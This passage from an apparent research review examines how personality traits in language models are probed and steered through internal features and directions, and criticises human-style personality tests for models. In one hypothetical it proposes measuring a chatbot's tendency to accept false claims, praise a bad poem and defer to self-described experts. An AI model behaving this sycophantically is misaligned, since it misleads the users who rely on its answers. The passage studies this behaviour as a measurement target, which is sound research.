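Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, studied a single model from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of people high on the trait and one typical of people low on it. They looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other. They then strengthened and weakened each of these features and kept those that clearly moved the model's answers toward one end of the trait when strengthened and toward the other end when weakened.

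Next, they tested one feature per trait on new situations in which the model had to choose between pieces of advice. Without intervention, the model chose the more extraverted advice 45% of the time. The share rose to 66% when they strengthened the extraversion feature and fell to 40% when they weakened it. The openness feature had almost no effect. The model chose the more open advice 52% of the time without intervention, 54% with the feature strengthened and 52% with it weakened.

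Zhang and colleagues made the same changes during a test of social abilities. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of these abilities when they altered the extraversion feature.

| Ability | Weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive skill | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Artistic skill | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Teamwork | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Detail management | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
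| Ethical competence | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

They interpret these gains and losses as similar to those of extraverted people. The evidence for that is weak. They matched the results to the psychological literature afterwards, and their discussion of extraversion leaves out its largest loss, in ethical competence. Some abilities were tested with very few questions. The scores for artistic skill are multiples of 1/13, so the rise from 0.46 to 0.77 is probably from 6 correct answers to 10. They also don't compare these effects with those of altering unrelated features, which might produce a similar mixture of gains and losses.

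In the experiment, one internal change affected several kinds of behaviour in this model. But a feature that can change behaviour when researchers alter it may not be what normally produces that behaviour. Subtracting a fixed amount can push the feature's activity outside its usual range. To find out how much a feature normally contributes, researchers would have to remove only its contribution in ordinary conversations.

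Strong interventions can also break the model. When Zhang and colleagues added an ordinary difference vector for neuroticism, only 14% of the model's answers were still valid. In one invalid answer, it kept repeating that it felt stuck. The valid answers had a very high average neuroticism score, but it would be odd to call this a neurotic model.

### Directions built from human trait words

A direction can make behaviours move together simply because of how researchers built it. Suppose the texts for "agreeableness" express sympathy, cooperation and modesty in equal measure, and each of these has its own direction in the model. The difference between the averages is then roughly

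$$v = \tfrac{1}{3}(v_{\text{sympathy}} + v_{\text{cooperation}} + v_{\text{modesty}})$$

Adding $v$ increases all three, even if they are independent in the model. The experiment would correctly show that $v$ raises the three behaviours together, but they would rise together because psychologists had grouped them under one trait. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) mentions this kind of averaging as a possible reason Big Five directions were better at detecting traits than at changing behaviour.

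Using separate directions doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), a study of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, found an overlap between the directions for agreeableness and openness. Removing the overlap made steering much less effective. The overlap could mean that the two traits share a mechanism in the model, or only that the texts about them use similar words. *PERSONA* (2026) attributes some of the similarities between its trait directions to word associations in the training data.

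A model also shows some traits as strongly as the test can measure even without steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two open models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. In the smaller model, steering raised the score for "hyperbolic" by 42 points on average but slightly lowered the score for "respectful", which was already high. A researcher who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the model has no direction for respect.

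*The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a wide range of characters instead of the Big Five. Lu and colleagues recorded the activity of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 models in 275 roles and calculated the directions along which it varied most. The main direction separated fantastical characters, such as a ghost or a bard, from assistant-like ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant. When they repeated the analysis with 240 trait words, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. This direction combines conscientiousness with emotional stability, which are separate dimensions in the Big Five. But the roles and words came from human language, and the directions describe differences between characters, not how the default assistant responds to different situations.

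Researchers can avoid assuming a human trait by starting from one narrow behaviour. For example, they could find the direction that separates answers in which a chatbot accepts a false claim about geography from answers in which it corrects the claim. They could then strengthen this direction and measure behaviours they hadn't used to find it, such as accepting false medical claims, praising a bad poem and comforting an upset user. If only the first became more common, the direction would reflect a tendency to accept false claims, but if all three did, something like agreeableness would be a reasonable name for it. Repeating the experiment with a direction built from another of these behaviours would show whether the same behaviours increase together.

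### Tests designed for language models

In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue for replacing human tests with tests developed specifically for AI. They compare a language model's personality score to the reading of a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm, where zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Human-like scores are not good evidence of human-like traits. A model that always chooses 4 on a five-point scale gets a 4 on forward-keyed items and, after reverse scoring, a 2 on reverse-keyed items. If half the items are reverse-keyed, its average is 3. In one large human sample, average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look quite normal.

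Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define attributes that suit language models, write items for them, test the items on a suitable sample and check whether the scores predict behaviour. Contreras's five factors are one attempt at this. But a conventional test needs a population on which to estimate its loadings, and a population of models is hard to define and changes quickly. One online leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them versions of the same few. Sühr and colleagues therefore suggest researchers may need methods that don't require a defined population.

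Behaviour rates, if–then signatures and interventions on internal activity all meet that requirement when researchers use them to describe a single model. Researchers still need to use them to make predictions that could easily turn out to be wrong, as Sühr and colleagues, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, demand of any test. For example, a researcher might predict that a chatbot will accept false claims from self-described experts at least twice as often as from other users, then test the chatbot on 200 new false claims. If it accepted them equally often from both groups, the prediction would have failed, even if the chatbot had scored as highly agreeable on a questionnaire.
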